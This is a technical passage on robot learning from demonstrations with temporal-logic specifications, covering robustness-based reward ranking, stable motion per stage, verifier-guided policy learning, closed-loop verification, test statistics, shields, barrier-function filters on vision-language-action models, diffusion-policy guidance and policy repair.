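### Ranking demonstrations by robustness

A formula can help to sort demonstrations by quality. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) turn a mixture of good and bad demonstrations into a reward function and then train a policy by reinforcement learning.

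The designer lists the rules and states which ones depend on others. For a robot on a grid, the rules might be to avoid obstacles, reach the goal, and reach it quickly, with each rule depending on those before it. The method gives these rules weights of 3, 2 and 1, then rescales the weights to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A demonstration's score is the weighted sum of its robustness values.

If a demonstration follows all the safety rules, the program spreads the demonstration's score over the states it visits, with later states receiving more. If a demonstration breaks a safety rule, the program assigns its negative score only to the states where the violation occurs. The program then adds up the rewards from all the demonstrations, giving more weight to those ranked higher.

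Finally, the robot practises with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The program adds the robustness of the run so far to the reward and ends a practice run as soon as the robot breaks a safety rule. The robot can therefore still break safety rules while it learns, but in at most one step per run.

The baseline was maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations without a formula. On a 5-by-5 grid, the ranking method needed 3 demonstrations and the baseline needed 70. On an 8-by-8 grid with holes to avoid, the ranking method needed 5 and the baseline needed 800. The baseline's demonstrations were all optimal, while the ranking method could also use poor ones.

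The saving in human effort is smaller than the numbers imply, because only the ranking method received the rules. It also needed 3,000 to 10,000 practice runs on the researchers' own grids. The baselines did not include behavioural cloning. The method offers no proof, because Puranic and colleagues checked the final policies by running them, though they acknowledge that verifying them would be ideal.

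The rewards also belong to single states, which is a problem for the drying rule. If one of the demonstrations on our grid is the wet four-move shortcut, it breaks the rule on reaching the charger, so the penalty falls on the charger, the one cell every successful run must reach. A reward that depends only on the cell is the same for wet and dry arrivals.

For tasks with several goals, Puranic and colleagues train a separate policy for each leg. This gives the robot some memory, since it keeps track of which goal comes next. On our grid, one policy could lead to the carpet and another from there to the charger. If the goals can be reached in any order, the program tries every order (120 for five goals) and keeps the run with the highest robustness for the remaining preferences.

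Experiments in *TGPO* (2025) suggest that the robustness of a finished run is a poor reward on its own. Puranic and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using demonstrations to assign rewards to states along the way.

### Learning a motion for each stage

A robot carrying soup on a spoon can follow the demonstrated path perfectly and still fail if someone knocks the spoon and the soup spills. A policy that observes only the spoon's position and angle will carry the empty spoon to the target, because these can be the same whether the spoon is full or empty, just as the robot at our junction may be wet or dry.

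*Temporal Logic Imitation* (Wang, Figueroa and colleagues, 2022) adds sensors that detect whether the spoon is touching the soup, whether it holds soup, and whether the soup has reached the target. Each combination of readings that occurs in the demonstrations defines a stage, called a mode. The soup task has four stages: reaching, scooping, transporting and done. The program cuts the demonstrations wherever the readings change and learns one motion for each stage.

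A solver turns a GR(1) formula into an automaton that chooses the next stage from the current readings. If the soup falls off during transport, the automaton returns to the reaching stage and the robot scoops again.

The proof requires two properties of the motion in each stage:

- **Invariance:** a robot that starts in the stage does not leave it before reaching the planned exit.
- **Reachability:** from anywhere in the stage, the robot eventually reaches that exit.

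For reachability, Wang and colleagues learn a dynamical system, a rule that gives a velocity for every position x:

dx/dt = Σ γ_k(x) A_k (x − x*)

The target x* is the average position at which the demonstrations left the stage. The matrices A_k and the positive weights γ_k(x) shape the motion. Training fits them to the demonstrations under a constraint that makes a measure of distance to x* shrink at every moment, so the robot heads back towards x* wherever someone pushes it.

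Convergence alone does not quite prove that the robot reaches the next stage. The proof puts the target x* on the boundary between two stages, and a motion such as dx/dt = −x gets ever closer to its target without reaching it in finite time. Moving the target slightly into the next stage would fix the proof.

Invariance is harder because the boundary of a stage isn't given in advance and is found only when the robot leaves the stage too early. When the sensors detect such an exit, the program places a flat boundary, called a cut, through the last position inside the stage. From then on, it reduces the part of the velocity that points towards the cut, reaching zero at the cut, so the robot slides along the cut instead of crossing it.

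This correction does not stop the robot from reaching its target. It removes a part of the velocity that points away from x*, so it cannot increase the measured distance. A cloned network has no such distance measure, and the same correction can leave the robot stuck at a cut.

### Results under disturbance

Wang and colleagues compared their method with plain behavioural cloning on a simpler, single-stage task. The cloned policy was a small neural network that predicted velocity from position. After training on one to three demonstrations, the robot had to reach a target without leaving a randomly generated region. Random noise shifted the starting positions from the demonstrated ones, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the workspace for small noise and 30 per cent for large noise. The table gives success rates.

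| Policy | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 88.9% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| Behavioural cloning with cuts | 91.9% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| Stable motion | 100% | 97.0% | 86.9% |
| Stable motion with cuts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With large noise, requiring stability raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, and the cuts added another 13. The researchers kept adding cuts until no early exits remained, which took four cuts, so the perfect score is partly a result of when they stopped. This test involves no choice between stages, so it measures the value of stable motions and cuts but not of the formula.

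In simulations of the soup task, a robot with the automaton but no cuts could spill, return, scoop and spill again in the same way without ever finishing. With cuts, it eventually reached the goal despite repeated disturbances. Six people disturbed the task on a real robot arm in a total of 30 trials, and the robot eventually succeeded in all of them. At 95 per cent confidence, this result is compatible with a failure probability of up to 9.5 per cent.

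The formula permits the robot to go from transporting back to reaching, so it allows spills. The theorem guarantees only that the robot will eventually finish, not that it will never spill, since a person can always knock the spoon. The cuts also come from real exits, so the robot has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is acceptable if the mistake is spilling soup but not if it involves lava.

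The theorem further assumes that

- the sensors detect every change of stage without error;
- every stage is a convex region;
- the number of disturbances is finite;
- disturbances lead only to stages that the demonstrations contain.

Since no expert demonstrates driving into lava, the last assumption excludes the accident that a safety rule is most needed to prevent. If the sensor wrongly detects soup on an empty spoon, the robot delivers the empty spoon, and the automaton does not send it back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that providing suitable stages, formulas and sensors can take considerable expertise, but argue that in a setting such as a factory, this takes less work than recording hundreds of demonstrations.

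In return, the method needs very little data. It used at most three demonstrations in any experiment, while Cowling's cloned policy needed about 100 for a simple task. The comparison is loose because Cowling's policies worked from camera images and had no ready-made sensors for the stages.

Later theory helps explain why the stable motions do so well. In 2025, Simchowitz and colleagues showed that small cloning errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous. But the learned motion here contracts towards its target by design, provided the arm's low-level controller follows the commanded velocities accurately.

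### Copying a slower controller

The expert can also be a program. A synthesised or optimising controller may choose good actions but take too long to compute them, or need a table too large for the robot's memory. A designer can train a smaller, faster policy to copy it. Unlike a person, a program can demonstrate an action from any state in the model, as often as the designer likes.

On our grid, the synthesised controller has a move for each of eight combinations of cell and automaton state. A designer can check a trained copy against all eight, and if every move matches, the proof also applies to the copy. The copy must observe the automaton state as well as the cell, or it will fail at the junction like any other policy without memory. For a table of a million entries, a copy that is 99.99 per cent accurate is still wrong on 100 of them, and any of those errors could lead to a violation.

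A continuous system has infinitely many states, so nobody can check them one by one. Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia (2019), in *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties*, look for mistakes and correct them in a loop:

1. The learner proposes a policy that agrees with all the expert's answers so far.
2. A verifier looks for a run in which this policy breaks the specification. If there is none, the loop ends.
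3. Otherwise, the program finds a state on the failed run where the policy disagrees with the expert, and adds the expert's answer for that state to the data.

This resembles DAgger, except that the verifier searches for runs that fail instead of using whatever states the policy happens to reach. The search runs in a model, so the failures do no damage.

The expert here is a model predictive controller that provides a range of acceptable actions. An action is acceptable if it reduces V, the controller's estimate of the remaining cost, at least λ times as fast as the expert's action does, for a chosen λ between 0 and 1.

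Suppose a robot is 2 m from its goal, its velocity is u, and V is the square of the distance. If the expert chooses u = −1 m/s, V falls at a rate of 4 per second. With λ = 0.1, a rate of 0.4 is enough, so any velocity of at least 0.1 m/s towards the goal is acceptable. Ordinary cloning would count any velocity except −1 m/s as an error. The wider range makes it easier to find a simple policy that works.

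Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use policies that are weighted sums of K fixed functions of the state. Each answer from the expert then rules out part of the space of possible weights. If the learner always proposes a suitable central point of the remaining space, the loop must end, either with an accepted policy or with almost no weights left. They describe the maximum number of rounds as proportional to K, but their formula for it grows roughly as K².

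A failure means that the chosen functions are probably too simple to match the expert, so the designer can add more and try again.

### What the loop proved and what it tested

The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, a car travelling at about 10 m/s had to return to the middle of the road from up to 2 m away. The loop found a working policy from the expert's answers in 16 states. In the second, an aircraft wing driven by a ducted fan had to settle into steady flight, and the loop needed answers in 46 states. When the researchers left out the sine and cosine of the wing's angle, the loop stopped after 20 rounds without finding a working policy.

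The baseline fitted the same kind of policy to the expert's actions by least squares, using complete runs from 10 to 1,000 starting states. It failed in every experiment, because the program always found a run that did not reach the goal. This is evidence against plain regression when the policy class is small and probably doesn't include the expert's policy. A large neural network trained on the same runs might have done better.

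The theorem is that any policy the verifier accepts satisfies the specification. This holds even if the expert is wrong, because a wrong answer can make the loop fail but can't make a correct verifier accept a bad policy. But the theorem requires a verifier that never accepts a bad policy, and the experiments used a search for failures instead. The search consisted of a million simulations from random starting states and a thousand targeted searches, and a policy counted as "likely correct" if none of these found a failure.

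A million independent successes show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3 in a million for starting states drawn in the same way. This bound rises to about 7 in a million after allowing for the 46 candidate policies, any of which could have passed by luck. That is far stronger evidence than 30 trials on a real arm, but it applies only to the simulated model. The finished car policy also worked in a few runs on straight and curved roads in a more detailed simulator.

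The specifications required only that the system reach its goal, so the car could leave the road on the way without violating them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left richer specifications and neural networks for later work. A search based on STL robustness could find runs that break rules about distances and deadlines. But the limit on the number of rounds no longer holds with a neural network. Retraining the network on a new failure can also change its behaviour in states where it was already correct, so the designer has to repeat the whole test after each round.

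*Natural Synthesis* used a similar loop in 2026, without demonstrations. GPT-5.5 proposed a circuit, a model checker returned a failing execution, and GPT-5.5 tried again. A circuit that passes the check is proven correct, because the circuits have finitely many states and the model checker covers every execution. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the corresponding problem for nonlinear continuous systems is undecidable, so no verifier can settle every case.

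## Verifying a cloned policy and overriding it at run time

The error bounds for behavioural cloning are too loose to certify a particular large network. A designer who wants a safety claim for a finished clone can try to prove that it satisfies the formula, or run it many times and count the violations. The designer can also attach a component that changes dangerous actions before the robot carries them out.

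### Proofs about the closed loop

Verification has to cover the closed loop of network and robot, because each action affects the network's next input.

On the grid, a model checker can follow the clone's moves through the product of cells and automaton states. For the clone that observes only the current cell and turns left at the junction half the time, the checker would find a failure that the training loss did not reveal, a path with probability one half on which the robot charges while wet.

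A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many possible states, and there are three main ways to deal with this. The table draws on the survey by Manganaris and colleagues. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero or its input, whichever is larger.

| Method | Formulas | Networks | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction | Any LTL formula | ReLU networks | Linear, in one version with random effects |
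| Set propagation | Reach one region and avoid another, or STL in one extension | Mostly shallow or moderately deep, some convolutional or recurrent | Accurate and mostly deterministic equations |
| Barrier certificate | Staying in a safe region | Any network that can be run on samples | Samples for training, equations for a proof |

As in synthesis, discrete abstraction divides the state space into regions, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An early example, from 2019, verified a simulated quadcopter that moved in two dimensions and sensed its surroundings with a laser scanner.

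Set propagation is a form of reachability analysis. It starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, then repeats this. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the policy is safe for the steps computed.

Suppose a clone drives a robot towards a person who is standing still. At a distance of d metres it commands a speed of d − 0.5 metres per second, and it updates the command every half-second. The next distance is

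d − 0.5(d − 0.5) = 0.5d + 0.25

so a robot that starts more than 0.5 m away never comes closer than that. A simple tool might compute the range of possible speeds and then the range of distances, as if any of those speeds could occur at any of those distances.

| Step | Actual distances (m) | Distances found by the simple tool (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
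| 2 | 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.625 | 0.275 to 0.95 |

After three steps, the tool can no longer rule out a violation, although none is possible. Better tools approximate the network by a polynomial with a known error, which preserves the connection between distance and speed. Even so, Manganaris and colleagues report that set propagation's successes have mostly been on small simulated problems, such as quadcopters and simplified cars.

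A barrier certificate proves safety without computing these sets. It is a function B that is negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never changes from negative to positive under the policy. In the example, B = 0.5 − d works. Each step halves B, so it stays negative, which proves safety for runs of any length.

For a complicated policy, designers train a second network on sampled states to serve as B. This network may still fail at states between the samples. A solver can search for such failures, and designers can add any it finds to the training data. B is a proof only once the solver shows that no failures remain. For a rule about the order of events, such as the drying rule, the state must also include the automaton's memory.

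These methods cannot handle most current robot policies. VLAs have up to billions of parameters and use transformers or diffusion models, which researchers have only begun to verify. A proof for a policy that acts on camera images would also need a model of every image the camera might produce in each state.

### How many successful tests are enough

Testing works for a network of any size. If the violation probability is ε and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

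n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.1, so a claim of less than 1 per cent needs 299 runs, as stated earlier. For ε = 0.001, it is 2,994.2, so a claim of less than 0.1 per cent needs 2,995 runs. Cowling's tests on a real arm included 1,340 trials in 17 days. At that pace, 2,995 runs would take about 38 days.

The designer has to choose the number of runs in advance. A test plan that tolerates one violation needs 473 runs to support the 1 per cent claim. If the designer retrains the policy after a violation, the count starts again at zero, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

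The claim also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the light is dim in one run in 100, and the clone breaks the rule in 20 per cent of dim runs but never in good light. Its violation probability is 0.2 per cent, and it has a 55 per cent chance of passing the 299-run test. If half the runs in winter take place in dim light, the violation probability rises to 10 per cent with the same policy.

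A weaker guarantee still holds if the designer can limit how often new conditions occur. When at most 2 per cent of runs take place under conditions that the tests did not cover, the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 to about 3 per cent, even if the policy fails in all of those runs.

A run-time monitor can help detect such changes. It evaluates the formula as the robot moves and can stop the robot when it violates the formula. Some monitors also predict the next few seconds so they can stop the robot before a violation. Stopping is safe for an arm above a table, but it may not help a car that is already skidding.

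### Shields

A shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield by solving a game between the robot and its environment. The game combines an automaton for the safety rules with a finite abstraction of the environment. The solver finds the winning region, as in synthesis, but the shield allows every action that is certain to keep the robot there instead of choosing one action per state.

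The shield can either remove forbidden actions before the policy selects one or replace a forbidden action afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues designed it for reinforcement learning, but the safety guarantee does not depend on how the policy was trained, so a shield works equally well on a cloned policy.

On the grid, the robot can always turn back if it has not broken a rule, so every state it can reach without breaking a rule is in the winning region. The shield blocks moves into lava and blocks a wet robot in the corridor from moving onto the charger. It allows a wet robot to turn right at the junction, because the robot can still return from the corridor.

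Suppose we attach this shield to the clone that observes only the cell. The shield keeps track of whether the robot is wet, which the clone has no memory of. Whenever the robot enters the corridor while wet, the shield sends it back to the junction, where the clone chooses at random again. The robot then never charges while wet, and it reaches the charger with probability 1, after ten moves on average.

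But with a deadline of six moves, the shield leaves the violation probability at 75 per cent. The robot now arrives late in three quarters of the runs, whereas without the shield it charged wet in half and arrived late in a quarter.

A clone that always turns right at the junction would never finish, because the shield would send the robot back each time the clone sent it into the corridor. This loop would not break any safety rule.

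A shield can enforce a deadline if the game also counts steps, because a missed deadline violates the specification at a definite moment. With a deadline of ten moves, the clone could make two wrong turns before the shield took over, but with six, the shield would allow only the expert's moves and the clone would have no effect. For goals without a deadline, such as returning to the carpet infinitely often, *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents a shield with a parameter that can be adjusted to set how strongly it interferes with the learned policy.

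When the shield rejects an action, several safe replacements may be available. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes choosing the best one as an open problem. If safety is the shield's only criterion, it could replace a step towards lava with a step away from the goal.

On the slippery floor, the start is outside the winning region, so no shield can guarantee safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes the risk of each action and forbids those above a threshold. With thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent, its agents had few violations while learning to cross a slippery area near lava. On our slippery floor, moving up from the start has a risk of 1.99 per cent, so a threshold of 1 per cent would forbid every move.

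### Filtering actions with a barrier function

Robots with continuous actions can use a control barrier function as a filter. For the rule of staying 0.5 m from a stationary person, h is again d − 0.5. If n is the direction from the person to the robot, as a vector of length 1, then a velocity u changes h at the rate n·u. The filter therefore requires

n·u ≥ −αh

If the clone's velocity satisfies this condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it uses the closest velocity that does, which is

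u + (−αh − n·u) n

Suppose the clone commands (0.5, 0) m/s when the robot is 0.7 m from the person, with n = (−0.8, 0.6) and α = 1. The robot would approach the person at 0.4 m/s, but the limit is 0.2 m/s. The filter adds 0.2n to the command, which changes the velocity to (0.34, 0.12) m/s, so the robot slows down and veers away from the person.

If the person stands exactly between the robot and its goal, the correction has no sideways component, so the robot slows down, stops just over 0.5 m from the person and never reaches the goal. This filter, like a shield that enforces safety rules, does not ensure that the robot completes its task.

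Fawn and Scheutz (2025), in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, try to ensure progress towards the goal as well as safety. They take a formula from a small fragment of STL, without "or" or nested temporal operators, and turn it into a function V that is 0 at the goal and 1 at obstacles. The filter requires V to keep falling at a minimum rate. They claim the result is provably safe and demonstrate it in simulation on a policy that moves a robot arm across a table.

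The claim has a gap, because V can be flat at some points between obstacles. At those points no velocity makes V fall at the required rate, and near them the robot may be unable to reach the required speed.

### A filter on a vision-language-action model

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attached a barrier filter called AEGIS to the VLA π0.5 without retraining the VLA. The filter needs the obstacle's position and shape, which the VLA does not supply, so a vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the obstacle most likely to get in the way. Other programs locate that obstacle with depth cameras and fit an ellipsoid around it. The filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one that encloses the robot's hand.

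They tested it in 1,600 simulated runs on 16 tasks with added obstacles. The table shows the results when the robot could both move and rotate its hand.

| Group of tasks | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with filter | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
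| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Avoiding collisions usually also helped with the task, since a robot that knocks things over can hide or move the object it needs. But on the long tasks, success fell by eight points. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the robot into positions that are rare in the training data, such as higher above the table, where the VLA may behave erratically. On the grid, the shielded clone likewise ends up in the corridor while wet, which no expert demonstrated.

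The averages don't show what share of runs were both successful and free of collisions. The share could be anywhere from 36.4 to 67.5 per cent with the filter, and was at most 17.1 per cent without it.

A theorem shows that the filter prevents collisions between the hand and the obstacle, provided that the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose it and the hand. Collisions still occurred in 31 per cent of runs. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the programs misjudged the obstacle's position or size. One of the cleaning steps always discards the 20 per cent of measured points furthest from the centre, which can cut off the ends of a long object. The theorem also doesn't cover the rest of the arm or a second obstacle.

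The filter adds only 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 2 per cent of the control cycle, and the robot still receives 20 commands a second. The added time presumably covers only correcting the action, since a vision-language model takes far longer to name an obstacle.

Some hazards are hard to describe as a distance between two shapes. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that uses a learned, compressed representation of the robot's observations. The filter let a diffusion policy trained on carefully chosen demonstrations work without unnecessary overrides, and it could also supervise a weaker policy. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes filters that also treat high uncertainty as a danger, so that the robot avoids unfamiliar states. These methods need less hand-written geometry, but a mistake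 in the learned representation can make the filter miss a hazard.

Preventing violations also does not help a policy that fails for other reasons. In *STeP* (2026), SmolVLA, a VLA, broke at least one added constraint in 53 per cent of runs and completed the task safely in 14 per cent. In the remaining 33 per cent, it broke no constraints but failed the task. A planner that replaced the VLA and used STL formulas completed the task safely in 80 per cent of runs and broke a constraint in the other 20 per cent.

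### Steering a diffusion policy

A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of actions and refines it over many steps until it resembles the demonstrated sequences. Different random starts can lead to different ways of doing the task, some of which may satisfy a rule that others break. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, use STL robustness to push the refinement towards sequences that satisfy the rule. Each step becomes

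a_{k−1} = μ(a_k, s, k) + λ∇J(a_k) + noise

where a_k is the action sequence with k steps of refinement to go, s is the robot's state and μ is the policy's usual refinement. J is the robustness of the states that the actions would lead to, and λ sets the strength of the push. A learned world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, supplies these states.

If the predicted path passes too close to a person, for example, the gradient ∇J shows how to change each action to increase the distance.

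In a simulated test of the method, an arm had to put a can into a box while keeping the can within 5 degrees of upright. The original policy broke this rule in 84 per cent of 50 runs. Guidance reduced this to 4 per cent, and the arm completed the task in every run with and without guidance. With two violations in 50 runs, the true violation probability could be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

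Generating several sequences and choosing the one with the highest robustness hardly helped, and violations still occurred in 82 per cent of runs. If the policy rarely proposes a sequence that keeps the can upright, there may be no good one to choose. Gradient refinement can change a sequence instead of only selecting one. The paper does not report how much delay this adds, but each refinement step requires a gradient through the world model.

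This method offers no guarantee, because the push may be too weak, the world model may be wrong, and J covers only the predicted steps. The method also needs conditions with a useful numerical margin. For example, if a robot has to switch on a light and the only measurement is whether the light is on, every path that misses the switch has the same robustness, so the gradient is zero and cannot guide the arm.

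*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in two earlier methods that generate states and actions together. For goals such as closing a drawer, the generated states satisfied the formula in every trial, but the robot often failed to reach those states when it carried out the generated actions.

The paper's own method trains a second network to predict which facts will hold after the next change of label, given the state and a proposed action sequence. An automaton tracks progress through the formula. The method gives each automaton state a value of γ^m, where γ is between 0 and 1 and m is the number of transitions still needed to reach an accepting state. A state that cannot reach an accepting state has value 0. The method chooses the action sequence with the highest expected value.

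This method would solve the problem at the junction without retraining the clone. Suppose the network predicts that the next place reached after a left turn is the carpet with probability 0.9 and the charger with probability 0.1, and that these probabilities are swapped for a right turn. With γ = 0.5, "dry" has value 0.5, "charged correctly" has value 1 and "violated" has value 0.

| Robot at the junction | Value of turning left | Value of turning right |
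|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.05 |
| Dry | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95 |

The robot goes left when wet and right when dry, as the expert did. The clone only has to propose both turns.

In simulation, a policy learned from six hours of recordings of people moving a robot arm among a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. The method satisfied six composite instructions in an average of 94.3 per cent of runs. For three additional safety rules, such as avoiding a region or holding the hand at a certain angle, the method adjusted the chosen actions with a robustness gradient. The average share of runs that both completed the task and followed the rule rose from 14 to 92.7 per cent.

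They acknowledge that the method does not guarantee satisfaction, partly because it looks only one change of label ahead. It also treats the predicted facts as independent. For the left turn in the table, it would give a 9 per cent probability to the robot being on both the carpet and the charger, which is impossible.

### Training the clone on its corrections

In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pair a learned policy with a safety controller that has a model of the system. At each step, the controller checks whether some sequence of later actions would keep the system safe after the policy's proposed action. If not, it substitutes its own action. A policy that needs constant correction may be slow and jerky, so they use the corrections as new training data.

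The simplest way to repair the policy is to run it with the safety controller, add the resulting safe runs to a dataset, retrain the policy on that dataset and repeat until the controller no longer intervenes. This is similar to DAgger, except that a program supplies the corrections and prevents dangerous mistakes during data collection.

The repaired policy may also copy the safety controller's clumsy actions. A second form of repair therefore modifies the safe runs so that their actions are closer to what the original policy would have done, without breaking the safety rule, and then trains the policy on the modified runs.

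A driving policy was cloned from manual driving at about 8 m/s in a simulator, and a frictionless patch was then added to a roundabout. The car skidded out of its lane. The rule required it to return within five seconds, but the original clone failed to do so. The table shows how the car drove after the patch appeared.

| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre |
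|---|---|---|---|
| Original clone | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Clone with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Simple repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Repair close to the original | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

Zhou and colleagues mark the safety controller's interventions on the original clone's path but do not count them. After five rounds of simple repair, the controller made no interventions. Each round used 10 runs, so at 95 per cent confidence the controller could still be needed in up to 26 per cent of runs.

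The closer repair also worked better when the slippery patch was removed. The car stayed in its lane, whereas after simple repair it steered inward where the patch had been and briefly crossed the inner boundary.

They also prove a bound on how much the interventions can add to the cost of a run. This bound grows with the square of the horizon when three or more interventions are likely. A simpler argument gives a better bound. The runs with and without the safety controller are identical until the first intervention, so if each step costs at most 1, the extra cost is at most the number of steps times the probability that the controller intervenes at all.

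A stronger reason for repair is that the safety controller is too slow to use on a real road. It took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its problem, while the network needed 0.0003 seconds. The car requires a new command every 0.03 seconds, so the safety controller would be 13 commands late, and a car at 8 m/s would have travelled about 3 m in that time. A simulator can be paused until the safety controller finishes, so repair lets the designer use a slow one during training. The only evidence that the repaired policy is safe is then its test results, unless a faster safety controller remains attached.

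Like DAgger, repair fails if the policy cannot represent the correction. On the grid, the shield sends a wet robot left from the corridor, while a dry robot should go right. The clone that observes only the cell cannot tell these cases apart, so after retraining on the shielded runs it would turn away from the charger half the time, even when dry.

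## What each method does when the constraint changes

When the owner of the grid switches to a waterproof robot, the designer can delete the drying rule from φ, which leaves

G ¬lava ∧ F charger

The automaton for this formula needs only three states: not yet charged, charged and violated. The backward search now reaches the start after four rounds instead of six, and the new controller goes up twice and then right twice. A clone that observes whether the robot is wet still turns left at the junction because the expert always did, and it takes six moves.

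The clone is slow but still safe. Removing a rule only adds to the runs the formula permits, so any policy that satisfied φ also satisfies the shorter formula. The two extra moves matter only if the owner also tightens the deadline; with five moves allowed, the clone would always be late.

Suppose the owner keeps the drying rule but closes the corridor, which adds G ¬corridor to φ. The charger's only neighbours are the corridor and a lava cell, so the backward search finds no permitted cell next to it and stops in its first round. The solver reports that no controller exists, and the owner can move the charger or reopen the corridor. The clone, however, drives through the corridor in every run.

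After the change, cloning's error bound is less useful the more often the expert breaks the new rule. The expert's runs never violate the shorter formula, so in that case the bound is as useful as before. With the corridor closed, every recorded run is a violation, so the bound gives no guarantee.

A designer can therefore first check the old recordings against the new rule. If nearly all satisfy it, the clone may need no change. If only some do, because the expert used several routes, the designer can retrain on those alone. On the grid, no recording would satisfy a rule that closes the corridor.

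### Changing the rule, the map or the labels

Dropping the drying rule changes only the formula, but the map can also change while the formula stays the same. If the two lava cells in column 3 become ordinary floor, the designer edits two labels and the solver finds a four-move route that avoids the water (right, up, up, right). The clone still goes through the water and takes its detour. If lava spreads into the corridor instead, the designer edits one label and the solver reports that the task is impossible, while the clone drives into the lava. An automaton inferred from demonstrations carries over to a new map in the same way as a formula.

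The designer had to label the corridor before using G ¬corridor to close it, because the labelling function had given it the same empty label as the start and the junction. On a known map, adding the label takes one line. A rule such as "do not enter the corridor while a cleaner is in it" takes much more work, because someone has to build and test a detector for cleaners and add their comings and goings to the model. If a cleaner may stay for ever, the solver again finds no controller, so the designer has to assume that the cleaner eventually leaves.

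A rule can also change in the middle of a run. Suppose the drying rule comes into force when the robot is already wet and standing at the junction. An automaton started then begins in its dry state, so the controller sends the robot to charge while wet. To prevent this, the designer has to feed the automaton the labels from earlier in the run, which works only if the log contains the facts the new rule depends on.

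### What each response costs

| Response | Work for each new rule | What the designer can then claim | What happens if the rule is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the controller | Edit the formula, map or labels and run the solver | A proof for the model | A complete solver proves it |
| Update a shield | Edit the safety rules and recompute the permitted actions | A proof of safety for the model, but not of finishing | The robot may stay safe without finishing |
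| Record new demonstrations and retrain | Record, train and test again | A measured success rate | The expert cannot demonstrate the task |
| Use a formula-conditioned policy | Write the formula and test the policy on it | A measured success rate | The policy acts anyway |

Recomputing often takes only seconds, though some problems take hours and current solvers cannot handle others at all.

Retraining can go wrong if the designer adds new recordings to the old ones. Suppose a clone learned from 200 recordings of a waterproof robot, which always turned right at the junction. The owner then buys a robot that has to dry off before charging, and the expert records 50 runs in which it turns left to do so. In the combined data, a wet robot at the junction turns right 200 times and left 50 times. Minimising the log loss makes the clone turn right with probability 0.8, so it charges while wet in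 80 per cent of its runs.

Training on the 50 new runs alone removes the conflict, but it discards anything else the policy learned from the old runs. The designer also has to repeat the safety tests.

### Correcting actions as the targets move

A shield lets the designer keep the old policy. If the corridor is closed, an updated shield blocks the right turn at the junction, and the robot stays out of the corridor but never charges. If the owner drops the drying rule, the updated shield lets a wet robot charge, but the cloned policy still takes its detour because the shield only blocks unsafe actions.

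*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) presents a method that corrects a policy's actions while it is still learning. "Dynamic" refers to places that move, such as a charging station on a vehicle, while the formula stays fixed.

Their barrier function measures how much time the robot has to spare. For a single target, it is

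b = τ − (D + vτ)/(u − d)

where τ is the time left, D the distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u the robot's top speed and d the largest disturbance. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s has 60 seconds to reach a charger 20 m away. The charger can move at 0.3 m/s, and disturbances can slow the robot by 0.2 m/s. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 20 + 18 = 38 m at 0.8 m/s, which takes 47.5 seconds and leaves 12.5 to spare. The robot may explore while b is large. As b shrinks, a small optimisation changes the policy's action by as little as possible to get the robot there on time. With several targets, the program first finds an order in which the robot can reach them all, then uses the smallest b.

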